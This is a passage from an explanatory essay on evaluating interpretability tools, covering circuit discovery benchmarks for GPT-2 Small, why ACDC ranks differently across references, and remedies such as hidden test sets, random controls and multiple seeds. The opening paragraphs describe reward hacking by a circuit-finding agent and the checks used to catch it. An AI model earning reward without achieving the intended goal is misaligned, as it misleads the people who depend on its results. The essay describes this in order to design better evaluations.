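This creates a risk of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without achieving what the designer wanted. For example, in the earlier network that outputs A OR B, the agent would get a higher reward for a circuit with one pathway than for the complete circuit.

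Khadka therefore checked the circuits in three ways that were not part of the reward. He checked whether each circuit contained the components that earlier researchers had identified. He also removed the circuit from the model and tested whether the model could still do the task. In the OR example, the model would still work through the pathway missing from the circuit, so this test would reveal the omission. Finally, he compared each circuit with a random one of the same size.

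After training on 12 tasks, the agent found circuits for seven new tasks without further training. Six of these tasks had published components, 44 in total, and the agent's circuits contained 42 of them. Removing the circuits reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits scored about 0.

The check on removal is the most convincing because it addresses a specific way to exploit the reward. Finding the published components is weaker evidence. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and even 480 random edges would touch nearly all of GPT-2 Small's heads and MLP layers, so a circuit could easily include the right components by chance. Random circuits are also easy to beat, because a few hundred random edges rarely form a working path through the model. In a harder comparison, Khadka used equally large circuits made from the edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, and the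 agent's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks.

Higher faithfulness may not even help with practical uses of a circuit. Seth and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking a model's components and removed the lowest-ranked 30% under each. Rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one seed, but it is a good reason to test a tool on its intended use as well as on the score it optimises. Similarly, matching pursuit improved reconstruction while its features got worse.

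### One tool, several rankings

A tool's rank can also change a great deal from one reference to another. ACDC was the best tool, or tied for best, on the InterpBench networks, but had the lowest scores on the IOI circuit in CircuitKIT. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced EAP and reported that it was better than ACDC, but Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on InterpBench. *IBCircuit* (2026) compared its method with ACDC on two tasks in GPT-2 Small, and each method did better on one of them.

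| Comparison | What counts as success | Result for ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Ranking the known edges of built networks highly | Best, level with EAP-IG |
| Seth and colleagues | Faithfulness on IOI when keeping 70% of the nodes | Lowest of six |
| Khadka | Fewest edges with faithfulness of at least 0.9 | Smallest circuit on eight of ten tasks, including IOI |
| *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* | Matching the nodes of circuits found by hand | Slowest, and no more accurate than the others |
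| *IBCircuit* | Matching the nodes of circuits found by hand | Worse than IBCircuit on IOI, better on comparing years |

Several differences in setup could explain the conflicting results of InterpBench and CircuitKIT. The InterpBench networks have very small gradients, which may handicap ACDC's rivals, and each network performs only one task. InterpBench scored edges at many cutoffs and measured whether they were correct, while CircuitKIT scored nodes at a fixed circuit size and measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. CircuitKIT's results also come from a single seed.

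Khadka tested the same task and model as CircuitKIT, IOI in GPT-2 Small. ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.9 with only 211 edges, while EAP-IG needed 1,000 and Khadka's own agent kept 1,123. ACDC can therefore work well on this task and model. Its poor result in CircuitKIT most likely came from the forced conversion to a fixed number of nodes, as Seth and colleagues suggest. The 15 nodes that ACDC ranked highest in their test included a full row of heads in layer 10 but none of the MLP layers that the task requires, which looks more like a product of the conversion than a discovery about the model.

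The choice of ablation probably matters less here. Setting components to zero differs from how ACDC searches, but ACDC also scored badly when the replacement values came from an altered input. A fault in one of the implementations could contribute too.

The original paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that all nine heads in one ACDC circuit belong to the published IOI circuit, whereas CircuitKIT's ACDC ranking placed only two of 15 published heads among its top 15 nodes. The two figures measure different things, since the first is precision and the researchers could let ACDC stop at nine heads. They also counted a head as correct if it was among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, an easier target than CircuitKIT's list of 15.

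### What the benchmark leaves out

Popular benchmarks also influence which problems researchers work on. IOI in GPT-2 Small appears in nearly all of these comparisons of circuit discovery tools, often alongside a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Researchers choose these tasks because their circuits have already been published, and most published circuits are for behaviours that a small part of a small model can perform.

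Khadka's work shows how behaviours with less compact circuits can drop out of an evaluation. He wanted to include induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before, but left it out because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 Small required a pool of about 16,000 candidate edges, far more than his agent could handle. His reason was sound, but if many developers do the same, they will produce tools that work well on compact circuits, and the published results will contain few cases where those tools fail.

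Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to those tasks. For MIB, they therefore chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that they had not. The method in *IBCircuit* did better than ACDC on IOI, so a test on IOI alone would have made it look like the better tool, but it did worse on comparing years, possibly because many different years are correct answers in that task.

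### Remedies and their costs

Generating new test cases is the most direct way to stop developers from fitting a tool to a known answer. SynthSAEBench can produce a new set of features on demand, and training an autoencoder on it is quick. New networks with known circuits take longer, at about one to eight hours of training each, and many attempts fail. Varying the test cases also adds noise, because some circuits are harder than others, so each tool needs more runs. A generator also gives all its test cases the same basic structure, so developers can still fit a tool to that structure. For example, changing the size of the groups would help against an autoencoder designed around groups of four siblings, but generating new feature directions would not.

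Hidden test sets do something similar for language models. MIB's private IOI sentences, for example, use names and objects that do not appear in its public data. But somebody has to maintain the server and run the submissions, and outsiders cannot check the hidden cases for mistakes. Even with hidden cases, a team that submits 20 versions and reports the best score will overestimate how well that version performs, so the organisers need to limit submissions or test the winner again on new data.

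Random controls are easy to run, and they can reveal problems with the benchmark as well as with the tools. On MIB's network with a known circuit, random rankings scored 0.44, although they should average 0.5. If chance can move the result by 0.06, small differences between tools on this one network probably mean little. A good control also has to be hard enough to beat, and Khadka's random circuits were too easy. Perfect controls exposed the problem with SCR, but they are possible only when someone knows the correct answer.

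Running several seeds reduces noise, but the computation needed rises in proportion. By Chanin's formula, evaluating each autoencoder three times reduces the smallest reliable difference from 3.9 standard deviations to about 2.3, and evaluating it five times reduces it to about 1.5. Repeating the evaluation does not reduce the random variation between training runs, which affected most of the scores he tested more than the choice of version did. Reducing that variation requires repeating the training, but each of his longer runs took about 12 hours on one GPU, and he trained those autoencoders with only one seed because more would have cost too much.

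Fixing the settings in advance prevents developers from using the answer to choose them. A developer can tune the tool on one group of networks and then use the same settings on a different group. But some tools need different settings for different networks, and a shared default will favour the tools it suits. Fixing the procedure for choosing settings instead would be fairer, provided the procedure uses only information that would be available for a language model. Scoring a tool across a range of settings, as MIB does with circuit size, avoids the choice, but this requires a ranking of components, which ACDC does not naturally produce.

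Reporting results on several references would have shown immediately that ACDC's rank depends on the setup. The drawbacks are that there may be no overall winner, and that researchers who can choose which references to report can again pick the most flattering ones. To prevent this, they would need to agree on the list beforehand and report every result. Using several references is probably the most useful remedy for deciding which tool to trust, because a tool that does well on references with different weaknesses is less likely to be exploiting any one weakness.

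### Why a shared benchmark is still worth having

Despite these problems, a standard benchmark has the advantage that researchers can't choose the test themselves. Researchers who design their own test have the same opportunities to tune their method, and can also choose the test. Suppose they can pick from three models, four tasks and three kinds of ablation. That gives them 36 possible comparisons, and with noise of 0.02, the best of 36 equally good results will look about 0.042 better than it really is, even if they never change a setting.

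A shared benchmark also makes results comparable. Mueller and colleagues object that new methods often rely on improvised evaluations whose results may not generalise. Seth and colleagues note that each method's code tends to have its own choice of ablation built in, so the published numbers cannot be compared. With a common test, other people can try to improve on a result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. Methods that apply nonlinear functions to activations did substantially better at locating intermediate values. They may be finding something real, or they may simply be flexible enough to fit almost anything. Researchers can investigate which is true because all the entries were scored in the same way.

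The most serious objection is that a shared benchmark also spreads its mistakes. If many developers choose designs by SCR or TPP, they may all make the same bad choices, whereas a hundred separate tests would at least be wrong in different ways. SAEBench's two faulty scores became part of the standard evaluation, but because the code and many results were public, one researcher could test the scores and warn everyone who used them. Checking a hundred private evaluations would have taken far more work, and probably nobody would have done it.
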